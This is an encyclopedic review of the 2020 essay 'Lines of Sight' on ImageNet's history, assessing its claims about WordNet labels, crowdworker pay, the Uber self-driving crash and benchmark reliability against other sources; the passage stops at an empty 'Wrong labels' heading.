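# "Lines of Sight": the 2020 Logic Magazine essay on the history of ImageNet

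## What the essay is and how it tells the making of ImageNet

*Lines of Sight*, by Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), is a magazine essay on the history of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million web images sorted under some 20,000 nouns. Researchers have used ImageNet since 2009 to teach computers to recognize objects. A yearly contest that used ImageNet images, held from 2010 to 2017, helped start the boom in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks.

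The essay appeared on 20 December 2020 in issue 12, "Commons", of Logic Magazine. Four of its five authors worked at Google: the sociologist Alex Hanna and the researchers Remi Denton, Andrew Smart and Hilary Nicole. The fifth, Razvan Amironesei, was a research fellow at the University of San Francisco. The byline uses Denton's earlier first name; the current Google Research staff page, *Remi Denton*, lists work from as late as 2026. Logic began in 2016 to take technology journalism beyond product reviews, according to *Logic(s) Magazine*, a page by Incite, the Columbia University group that helped to relaunch the magazine as Logic(s) in 2023.

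Hanna and colleagues argue that nobody can understand today's AI systems without understanding the datasets behind them. They think the choices a dataset's makers make carry over into the tests that researchers build from it, however objective the scores look. Knowing a dataset's history, in their view, should help people trace the harms of AI systems to their origins and see that the dataset could have been different. They call this kind of history a genealogy.

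"Lines of Sight" begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, and then gives a short primer on machine learning. Four titled parts follow. "Chair Inherits from Seat" tells how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet at Princeton. "Convolutional Cat Ears" covers the contest and the neural network that won it in 2012. "Algorithms of Oppression" is about the offensive categories and skewed images that came into ImageNet from its sources, and "A Genealogy for the Many" sets out the questions the authors want people to ask about any dataset.

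### Training data, testing data and benchmarks

Instead of writing rules for recognizing a cat, a machine learning engineer gives a program many examples, called training data, and the program extracts patterns from them. Hanna and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a cat detector whose training data show cats only inside homes. It will do badly with a cat in a yard because all its patterns come from indoor pictures.

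To test the program, the engineer runs it on a second set of images, called the testing data, and counts the right answers. The score depends on which images are in this set. If it also lacks outdoor cats, the program may identify every cat in the test but still fail to recognize cats outdoors, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the score.

A benchmark is a set of training and testing data that many groups share so they can compare their methods. Hanna and colleagues call ImageNet the most important benchmark in computer vision and perhaps in AI as a whole, though the comparisons that made it famous came from a yearly contest, the ImageNet Challenge, which used only 1,000 of ImageNet's categories.

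### From hand-built detectors to millions of web images

When Li entered the field in the early 2000s, a computer vision program scanned an image piece by piece with a set of pattern detectors, then combined their responses to guess what the image showed. One detector might respond to sharp corners, such as the tips of a cat's ears, and another to rounded edges, such as those of a dog's ears. Researchers had to design most of these detectors by hand, and Hanna and colleagues present that labor as the problem Li set out to solve.

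Li has described the problem a little differently. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, call hand-designed templates a bottleneck, but they also point to a shortage of varied images. The most popular object-recognition dataset of the time covered only twenty kinds of object. Their key assumption was that even the best algorithm would generalize poorly from data that did not reflect the real world. In *Where have we been?*, a talk given as the contest came to an end, Li and her former doctoral student Jia Deng (2017) gave the same motive, saying that they had wanted to move the field's attention from modeling to data. Getting rid of handmade detectors was more a consequence of the project than its plan.

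Li joined Princeton in January 2007. There, according to the essay, she met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet. WordNet is a database that arranges English words by meaning. Its nouns form a tree in which "chair" sits under "seat", "seat" under "furniture", and so on up to "entity". Fellbaum's team had wanted to attach one picture to each entry under the name ImageNet, but had found the task too large. Li took over the name and set out to collect many pictures per entry.

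The meeting is well attested. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025), an article for the university's computer science department, adds that Li and Fellbaum had neighboring offices. They were neighbors because Fellbaum worked in computer science, though Hanna and colleagues place her in psychology, the field of WordNet's founder, George Miller. The origin of the name ImageNet is less certain. Schwarz writes that Li chose it after she learned about WordNet, while Li and Krishna say only that they formed it by analogy.

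Senior colleagues told Li that the project was too ambitious for a junior professor. Her applications for federal money failed, with comments that the proposal's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman. Both accounts rest on Li's own recollection, though her memoir is specific about the discouragement. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes from the memoir a mentor's remark that "you've taken this idea way too far". Hanna and colleagues leave out her main ally, Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor who is not related to her. He championed the project, and he and his students, including Deng, helped build it.

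To fill the categories, the team sent WordNet's terms to several image search engines. Hanna and colleagues add that the team also took pictures from sites such as Flickr, and that Li later described using changing IP addresses to get around the sites' defenses against scraping. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the collection, mentions only search engines as sources but describes the gathering in more detail. Each query returned a few hundred to a thousand images, so the team ran many queries for each synset, WordNet's term for a group of words that share one meaning. They searched for every synonym in the synset and added words from the parent categories where WordNet's definition contained them, so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Then they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them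 more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average, though only about one in ten search results was correct.

People then had to look at the candidates. The essay goes straight to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which Li and Deng list as their third attempt. The first relied on Princeton undergraduates, until the team did the arithmetic. With 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidates in each, three people checking every image and a speed of two images a second, the job would take

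40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years of unbroken work for one person. For the second attempt they tried to let algorithms share the selection, and gave this up because a dataset made that way could only match the best algorithms of its time. Mechanical Turk then brought in 49,000 workers from 167 countries. Hanna and colleagues quote Li calling it a "godsend", and the word is indeed in the 2017 slides.

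### How big ImageNet was, and when

The essay's clearest factual slip is about the dataset's size. Hanna and colleagues write that the team completed a first version in 2009, and in the next sentence that the finished dataset held fourteen million images in twenty thousand categories. Readers will take these figures to describe the first version, which was less than a quarter of that size. The later totals barely changed after collection stopped. History of Information's *ImageNet, an Image Database and Ontology* recorded the same totals in September 2020 as in October 2013.

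| Stage | Images | Categories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in the 2009 paper | 3.2 million | 5,247 | Deng and colleagues |
| Goal stated in 2009 | about 50 million | most of some 80,000 | Deng and colleagues |
| Nearly complete, 2010 | more than 14 million | not given | Schwarz |
| Totals in 2013 and 2020 | 14,197,122 | 21,841 | History of Information |
| Subset for the contest | 1.4 million | 1,000 | Understanding AI |

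ImageNet's makers have conflated the two versions in the same way. One of Li and Deng's slides puts "15M" next to a citation of the 2009 paper.

The difference matters for the essay's argument because the 2009 version had no branch for people. It consisted of twelve branches of WordNet's tree: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. The baseball players and scuba divers whom Hanna and colleagues mention came in as ImageNet grew, along with the labels for people that later caused most of the trouble.

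The essay also overstates two smaller points. The team covered only about a quarter of WordNet's noun synsets, though the essay says they ended up with many images for each noun. Tiny Images, which other researchers had made by sending WordNet's words to search engines, already had 80 million images, so ImageNet was not the largest public dataset in computer vision at the time, at least by image count. The pictures in Tiny Images measured 32 by 32 pixels, and perhaps 10 to 25 percent matched their labels, so Deng and colleagues claimed only to have the largest *clean* image dataset.

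### The contest and AlexNet

Li's team presented ImageNet in 2009 as a poster at a conference in Miami Beach, where they handed out branded pens and keychains to little effect. They launched the ImageNet Challenge the next year to win users, modeling it on an older contest called PASCAL VOC. Every entrant received the same labeled training images, and their programs then had to name the objects in unlabeled images. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right category was not among a program's five best guesses.

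Hanna and colleagues go from the launch straight to 2012, skipping the first two contests, when ImageNet had little effect. Eleven teams took part in 2010, and the winners in both years used support vector machines, an established method that separates categories by finding the widest gap between their examples. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Understanding AI reports that Li writes in her memoir that she began to wonder whether ImageNet was a lost bet.

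In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, in the ImageNet competition. Such a network passes an image through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. During training the program adjusts the layers to reduce its errors, and the early ones come to respond to simple patterns, such as the edge of a cat's ear, without anyone having to design a detector for them.

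The essay says that AlexNet won "by a previously unimaginable margin" but gives no figures. According to the online history *The Vision Revolution (2012–2017)*, AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3 percent and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent, so AlexNet made about two-fifths fewer errors. The 15.3 percent figure fits the 85 percent accuracy in Understanding AI's account. Li and Krishna misreport the difference as accuracy "41 percent higher", when accuracy rose from about 74 to 85 percent. The essay's phrase is fair, given the near standstill of 2011. The winning error rate kept falling after AlexNet, and Li and Deng's chart shows a drop from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016.

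### "Contingent and accidental"

Hanna and colleagues conclude from this history that AI's reliance on massive amounts of data is "contingent and accidental", and that the field's present course was one of many possible paths. They make this claim in one sentence and do not describe the other paths.

Much of the record supports "Lines of Sight". Li had an office next to a WordNet researcher, and Amazon opened its marketplace two years before she needed it. In 2006, Nvidia released the software that let scientists run their own calculations on its graphics chips. AlexNet needed that software, though Nvidia hadn't made it with neural networks particularly in mind. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks either. She and Deng had counted on a breakthrough in object recognition and on ImageNet becoming a benchmark, but they listed the return of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes".

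Dotan and Milli (2020) make another argument for contingency in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, which the essay does not use. One method may do better with few examples and another with many, so which counts as better depends on the size of the dataset in the test. A contest with more than a million images favors the method that works best with large datasets, and its win persuades researchers to hold more contests of that sort. Companies also build software and chips for the winning method, which gives it a further advantage in the next comparison. On this account, ImageNet changed the standard of success as well as the leading method, and researchers who cared more about small datasets or low energy use might have settled on another standard.

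But deep learning had begun to recover before the contest existed, and without ImageNet. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a neural network to recognize speech on Nvidia's chips, and the results were good enough that Hinton told a conference of machine learning researchers to buy the hardware. AlexNet's design was also old. It differed little from the networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting, except in scale. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 adjustable parameters and AlexNet had 60 million. Methods that had worked on handwritten digits needed faster chips and more examples, and both were on their way. Tiny Images shows that another group besides Li's was collecting pictures by the million.

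"Accidental" is the less justified of the two words. Li sought out data deliberately, because she had seen algorithms improve with larger and more varied training sets when she built an earlier collection, Caltech 101. Hanna and colleagues themselves write that deep learning models become more accurate with more data. That is a technical reason for AI to rely on data, and it would have applied whoever won in 2012. They make a much better case that the particular dataset was accidental. Li might well have used a different list of categories if someone else had worked in the next office, but it is hard to see why AI would then have needed fewer images.

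## The categories from WordNet and the workers who checked the images

Li's team took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a choice that Hanna and colleagues single out as particularly harmful. They say that ImageNet's racist, sexist, homophobic and transphobic assumptions came "directly from WordNet", and that search engines supplied skewed pictures. Both claims are mostly right, but they leave out some decisions by ImageNet's makers and the effect of having workers check the images.

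### How a noun became a category

The ImageNet team took WordNet's synsets, with their definitions and places in the tree, and looked for pictures of each. Every link in the tree means "is a", so anything in the "chair" category was also a seat, a piece of furniture and, at the top, an "entity".

Sorting photographs into WordNet's categories is reasonable for chairs, which look enough alike that people can usually recognize one in a photograph. But WordNet also has nouns for people. In *Excavating AI* (2019), an essay on the politics of image collections, the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen write that "person" was one of ImageNet's nine top branches, alongside "artifact", "animal" and "fungus", and had more than 2,800 categories below it. A photograph can show that someone is a trumpeter, but not that they are a debtor, or whether they are an assistant or an associate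 professor, which were separate categories in ImageNet.

Some of these words don't describe a kind of person. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, point to "stranger" and "friend", which make sense only in relation to somebody else. They also found separate categories for "president" and "ex-president", although the US presidents pictured in the first had since left office.

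The tree itself could be insulting when it classified people, whereas putting a chair under the wrong heading hurts nobody. ImageNet had "bisexual" under "sensualist", so by the "is a" rule every bisexual person was a sensualist.

### Offensive labels

The essay's main illustration is ImageNet Roulette, a website that Crawford and Paglen launched in 2019. They trained a neural network only on ImageNet's person categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the site looked for a face and the network labelled it. The Guardian journalist Julia Carrie Wong got an ethnic slur. Jamal Jordan, a video editor at the New York Times, got a string of words for "Black", some offensive, whichever picture he tried. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reports that an editor at the Verge was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant".

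ImageNet Roulette showed that anyone could use ImageNet to build a program that insults people. It couldn't show how often this happened in practice, because its network had only person labels. Crawford and Paglen called the site a provocation and acknowledged that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognize objects. The ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories included only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

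In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues from ImageNet's own team had twelve graduate students go through all 2,832 person categories and flag any that might cause offense. The students marked 1,593 as unsafe, more than half. Ruiz reports that 438 of these labels were offensive in any context and the other 1,155 were "sensitive". Yang and colleagues counted words like "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as sensitive.

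Other datasets built on WordNet are good evidence that it was the source of the offensive labels. Different teams used the same list and ended up with the same kind of label, which Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, call the "WordNet effect". They found racial slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a collection of some 80 million small pictures. In a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories. After the press covered a draft of the paper, the curators of Tiny Images at MIT withdrew the dataset. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, counts the withdrawal as a result of the audit, as Hanna and colleagues do. Hanna had a connection to the audit, since Prabhu and Birhane thank her for comments on an earlier version of their paper.

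In 2009 the ImageNet team removed every synset whose WordNet definition explicitly marked it as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur. The offensive synsets that remained had no such mark, or had an offensive synonym. So the team knew that WordNet contained insults and relied on WordNet's marks to find them.

ImageNet's makers decided to use insults from WordNet as labels for photographs of people. A dictionary has good reason to include insults, since people use them and readers look them up, but that doesn't justify applying them to someone's photograph. Crawford and Paglen found a photograph of a child in sunglasses in the category "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". WordNet supplied those words but not the photograph. A search engine returned it, probably because of a caption or tag, and paid workers approved it.

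### Skewed pictures under harmless labels

For their second claim, Hanna and colleagues draw on Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor of information studies at UCLA. Noble has explained how search engines return sexualized images of Black, Latina and Asian women, and how they return images of mostly white men for words like "professor". Hanna and colleagues write that such assumptions "filtered into ImageNet", but they give no example from ImageNet. They also date the searches to the early 2000s, whereas Li (2010) reports in *Crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* that the collection grew from nothing in July 2008 to 3 million images that December.

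Yang and colleagues found that the pictures labeled "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Nearly all the beekeepers were pictured with bees, and the mothers were holding children. Luccioni and Crawford report that "rapper" contained only Black men and "legal representative" only men in business suits. Deleting offensive words does not fix these categories, because their labels are inoffensive.

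The overall proportions are less certain. Prabhu and Birhane ran face-analysis software on the contest images and counted about 74,000 men and 27,000 women, or 27 percent women. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact on accuracy* cites a 2019 analysis that found roughly 40 percent were women and about 1 percent were over 60. Women are underrepresented in both counts, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on either. Prabhu and Birhane themselves call guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed.

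In Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, Kaiyu Yang, who led the team's review, says that search engines' results are biased and "this is why the distribution in ImageNet is also biased". According to the team's own research, the workers' checking was a second cause. People are more likely to approve a picture that fits a stereotype, and ImageNet's workers tended to agree only on the most distinctive pictures. A photograph of a Bahamian in ordinary clothes was therefore unlikely to come up in a search, and even less likely to be approved by the workers.

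Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 person categories. It classified 55.9 percent of test images correctly overall, and 89 percent of those in the category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed ancient artifacts, some with no person in them, and were easy to tell apart from photographs of people.

Prabhu and Birhane also looked for harm in the images themselves, apart from their labels or proportions. They used software to estimate the number, age and sex of the people in the contest images and to score each image for nudity. The scores led them to five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts, which they searched by hand. They found 62 images that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or showed women photographed without consent on beaches or up their skirts. They could identify some of the women in such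 categories with a reverse image search. Because the hand search covered only five categories, 62 is a minimum and not an estimate for the whole dataset. A review of offensive labels would have missed all of these images, because words like "bikini" are not offensive.

### Was the cleanup quick?

Hanna and colleagues write that ImageNet's creators, "to their credit", "quickly sanitized" the dataset of offensive labels for future users. "Quickly" is generous, because Yang and colleagues say in their announcement that the review began on 1 September 2018, about nine years after ImageNet's first release. In January 2019 the team stopped downloads of everything except the contest images. They announced their findings on 17 September 2019, while ImageNet Roulette was spreading online and five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition on the subject in Milan. The publicity may have affected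 the timing of the announcement, but it didn't cause the review, and the team had already submitted its paper in August.

After the students had passed 1,239 categories as safe, workers on Mechanical Turk rated from 1 to 5 how easily each one called up a mental image. The team recommended against training models on categories with an average rating below 4, which left only 158.

| Person categories | Number | Images |
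|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both steps | 158 | 133,697 |

The rating measures the wrong thing, as Yang and colleagues partly concede. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, presumably because people can easily imagine a daughter, but the only sign in a photograph that a woman is a daughter is that she is female. Luccioni and Crawford argue more broadly that it is a mistake to read someone's identity from a picture at all, and that filtering the list of words therefore can't solve the problem.

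According to *An Update to the ImageNet Website and Dataset* (ImageNet, 2021), the cleaned version of the full dataset came out on 11 March 2021, almost three months after "Lines of Sight" appeared. When Hanna and colleagues praised the cleanup, the team had blocked the old version and promised a new one, but had not yet announced its release. The update reports 2,702 deleted categories, while Luccioni and Crawford count 2,674. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the category total for the first two rows of the table, and the number of images in the dataset fell by exactly the image total for those rows, 1,043,587.

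Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from removed categories still in the new version, because the same picture had often been in more than one category. Pictures once labeled "cover girl" remained under "G-string", for example, and some from "lover" remained under "bosom". The surviving category "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualized pictures of women, many of them pornographic.

The old copies are a bigger problem. In a popular public library of computer vision models, Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 that were trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the ImageNet website no longer offers, and 38 used copies kept by companies. Of those 38, 32 used Google's copy, which had all the old categories plus two more. Hanna and colleagues, four of whom worked at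 Google, had correctly guessed that the offensive categories were "potentially replicated" in the industry's internal datasets. Developers often replace the original labels when they adapt a model to a new task, so not all these models necessarily give people offensive labels. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni argues that the bias still carries over through what the model has learned from the pictures.

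The team next addressed privacy in the contest images, where people often appear in the background of pictures of objects. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17 percent, which is nearly three times the number of images in which Prabhu and Birhane's software had found people. The team then made a version with the faces blurred and reported that this made very little difference to accuracy. The ImageNet website offers the blurred version alongside the original.

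### What the workers did

All of these pictures had passed a human check. Li and Deng first planned to use Princeton students, whom they called "Miserable Undergrads" on a slide, but they abandoned that plan. In her 2010 slides, Li concluded that no graduate student would want to do the 19-year job either. The team discovered Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008.

A worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every picture that contained the object, even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Some workers skipped the definitions, so the team added a quiz. The quiz was necessary because WordNet includes some unexpected meanings, such as "box" for a marked area on a baseball field.

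Several people voted on each picture, with more votes collected for harder categories. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures from each category. They used these votes to calculate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be. Two votes in favor and none against made it 97 percent likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83 percent likely that it showed a Burmese cat. A third vote in favor raised the figure for Burmese cats to 90 percent. For the remaining pictures, they collected votes until the probability passed a set threshold.

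A separate group of people checked samples from the mammal and vehicle branches and found 99.7 percent of the labels correct. Whether a picture shows a Burmese cat has a right answer, and enough careful voters will usually find it. But Crawford and Paglen found a picture of a woman lying on a beach towel labeled "kleptomaniac." There is no right answer to whether that label fits, so the votes in such a category can only measure whether the workers agree. Deng and colleagues expected workers to disagree about things that can't be seen, so that few or no pictures would get through. Yang and colleagues explain that this failed because people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows something, and with so many candidates a few will always collect enough votes.

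Ruiz writes that the prejudices of these low-paid workers are inevitably reflected in the system. The workers had some influence, since they could leave a picture unclicked, but they didn't choose the words or the candidate pictures and couldn't give a picture a better label. Prabhu and Birhane put more of the responsibility on the task's designers and think explicit instructions could have kept out the pictures taken without consent.

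### Pay and the "chained prisoners" slide

Hanna and colleagues ask whether the workers were "fairly remunerated" but give no figures. Deng and colleagues describe the task and the voting in detail without saying what they paid. The amount of work is easier to estimate. Yang and colleagues put the number of candidate pictures at over 160 million, and Crawford and Paglen say that workers sorted 50 a minute on average. As an illustration, a single pass through all the candidates would have taken

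160,000,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 53,000 hours,

or about 27 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The real total must have been higher because most pictures needed more than one vote. Spread evenly over some 50,000 workers, one pass comes to about an hour each.

In a 2008 presentation on using Mechanical Turk to label images, reproduced in slides at Georgia Tech, Alexander Sorokin put the price of labeling 100,000 items at $5,000, or five cents each. ImageNet may have paid a quite different rate, especially since its workers judged many pictures in one task.

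Li raised the question of exploitation publicly in the 2010 slides, one of which reads, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" Li answered in the next few slides with a survey of Mechanical Turk workers by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University. On one of them, Li marked a typical Stanford graduate student's income, apparently to suggest that many workers were no worse off. The slide that follows is about the US economy in 2008 and 2009, with the comment that the project hired more than 25,000 workers in that time.

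This is a weak defense. A worker's income doesn't show what a task paid, and someone with a good salary can still be underpaid for an hour's work. If the average worker spent only a few hours on ImageNet, "hired" also overstates the arrangement. The workforce was becoming less American, too. *Ethics and tactics*, an article on Mechanical Turk, reports that people in India made up 5 percent of survey respondents in November 2008 and 46 percent in February 2010. It also describes a growing international group of workers who earned less than $10,000 a year, some of whom needed the money for basic expenses. The slide's joking question is easy to answer, since nobody was in chains. It is harder to judge whether the pay was fair, and Li's slides don't give the rate.

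The essay has only a few sentences on the workers. Hanna and colleagues say that Li's team hired people around the world to check the pictures, and later describe them as part of "a growing underclass of invisible tech workers". They give no numbers and quote no workers. Li and Deng thanked the workers in 2017, but their closing slide lists colleagues and friends by name and the workers as a single entry, "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers".

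After moving to the Distributed AI Research Institute, Hanna returned to the subject in *Shifting the Frame* (Hanna, 2023), a talk on the labor behind ImageNet. Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab hosted the talk. Hanna uses testimony from the people who labeled the images, which the essay lacks, and also considers the people in the pictures and those who took them. The essay only raised the question of fair pay, while the talk's abstract calls annotation labor in the AI industry generally "low-paid and exploited".

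## Whether benchmarks mislead and whether more data helps

Hanna and colleagues argue that benchmarks can mislead because people decide what goes into them, yet the AI industry treats the scores as objective. They conclude that a system can score well and still fail people in use.

"Lines of Sight" gives weak evidence that the industry trusts the scores. It quotes startup founders who call ImageNet the "de-facto" dataset for new algorithms, and notes that most major machine learning packages make it easy to test a model on it. This proves that ImageNet was popular, but not that anyone thought its scores were objective. The way companies advertise is better evidence. Baack et al. (2026) observe that developers still feature benchmark results in press releases, blogs and system cards, despite growing doubts about whether the results reflect real use.

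Hardly anyone disputes that benchmarks reflect choices. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), for example, that the organizers of the ImageNet Challenge added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder.

The essay illustrates the last step with its cat detector, and the step holds even if the test includes a few difficult cases. Suppose a driving program is tested on 10,000 street scenes, ten of which show someone crossing away from a crosswalk. A program that misses all ten people can still score 99.9 percent. It is harder to say whether anything like this happened in the case that opens the essay.

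### The death of Elaine Herzberg

An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Hanna and colleagues write that the car's sensors had detected an object six seconds before the crash, that the software tried several labels without settling on "pedestrian", and that it "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The quotation is accurate and comes from the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash.

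Uber's program labeled each object it detected and used the label to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it treated anything labeled "other" as standing still. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Herzberg's label kept changing, so the program repeatedly discarded the positions that showed she was walking across the road.

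| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
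| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A consistent label of "pedestrian" might have been enough for the program to predict the crossing. It assigned no particular goal to people away from a crosswalk, but it could use their speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept recognizing them as pedestrians. The line about jaywalkers in both the NTSB's report and the essay is therefore a little too sweeping.

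At 1.2 seconds the program detected an emergency. Uber had worried about false alarms, so it designed the program to hold back emergency braking for one second while the program checked the danger or the human operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. By the end of it the program could no longer avoid the crash, and in that case it was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

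The essay never mentions the operator. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against the complacency that automation causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

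Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's program was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Hanna and colleagues overstate their case when they write that Herzberg's death "makes clear" that benchmarks can be misleading. They reasonably infer that Uber had "most likely" tested the software on internal benchmarks, but the NTSB did not name a misleading test score among the causes. Uber's engineers decided how the program should treat people away from crosswalks and when it should brake. Those decisions were not caused by a bad test, though a better one might have exposed them.

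The case does support the weaker claim that tests with more people crossing in the middle of the road might have revealed the problem, since the program never recognized a woman walking with a bicycle. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, but ordinary driving had evidently not been enough. *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that most road footage is uneventful, so developers simulate rare events such as people running into the road.

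After the crash, Uber ran the sensor data through newer software and reported that the new version would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer held back emergency braking. Uber had made other changes too, so the rerun can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from better training data.

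### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Machine learning researchers have a good reply to the essay where a benchmark's job is to compare methods. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set for the ImageNet Challenge by repeating the original procedure. They collected Flickr pictures from about the same years, had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. Every program did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The two scores lay close to a straight line:

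new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percent.

AlexNet's score fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the best program's fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. But the ranking hardly changed, and AlexNet came 64th on both tests.

The newest programs lost slightly less than the old ones on the new images. If researchers had tuned their programs to the old test images over the years, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they got the original scores back almost exactly. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* traces ImageNet's easiness to choosing pictures by looking at them, which favors stereotypical ones. Shirali and Hardt built a comparable dataset by searching captions alone, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on it.

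In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to make a dataset the size of ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. It has 1,000 categories, none of which are in ImageNet, with 1,000 web images in each. A program chose the images from their captions, and nobody checked its choices. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs on the dataset from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent ones. Accuracy ran from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative gains over AlexNet were about the same.

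This result is some evidence against the essay's suggestion that AI's present course was one path among many, since the same designs would apparently have performed best on a benchmark with different categories and no paid workers. It doesn't refute Dotan and Milli's argument that large datasets favor certain methods, because ImageNot is as large as the contest's training set. Researchers had also developed these designs in a field that rewarded success on ImageNet, so the experiment can't show what they would have invented with a different benchmark.

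Moritz Hardt has since made the general case for benchmarks in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an article of the same name, he lists the ethical objections, including bias and the exploitation of workers, and writes, "All of this is true." In defense of benchmarks, he argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although the accuracy figures don't.

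Model rankings on ImageNet don't always carry over to practical tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, such as spotting skin cancer or identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Among models that scored above 70 percent on ImageNet, ten more points there brought at most about half a point on four of the six tasks. The tasks still left room for improvement. For detecting eye disease, changing the training images and adding more of them helped when a better network design did not. Fang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet predicts success on other pictures from the web much better than on medical or scientific images.

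Hardt also thinks the stability of the ImageNet years has not carried over to language models. Developers train these models on so much of the web that outsiders don't know which ones have already been trained on material relevant to a given test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that language model benchmarks give conflicting results even when they are meant to test similar skills. They propose training every model on the same relevant material before comparing them, and tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks.

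Unlike a researcher choosing between two network designs, a company that wants to put a car on the road needs to know how often the car will fail to recognize someone and what will happen then. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score can support a decision of this kind only if the decision rule reflects the actual gains and losses, treats groups fairly and has no harmful effects on the wider system. A ranking provides none of this, and the best program in a contest may still be too dangerous to use. Accuracy is closer to what the company needs, but Recht and colleagues found that it fell by more than ten points even when they carefully tried to keep the test the same. The replication studies therefore support Hanna and colleagues on safety. They mainly weaken the essay's suggestion that a benchmark's peculiarities decide which methods win.

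### Wrong labels

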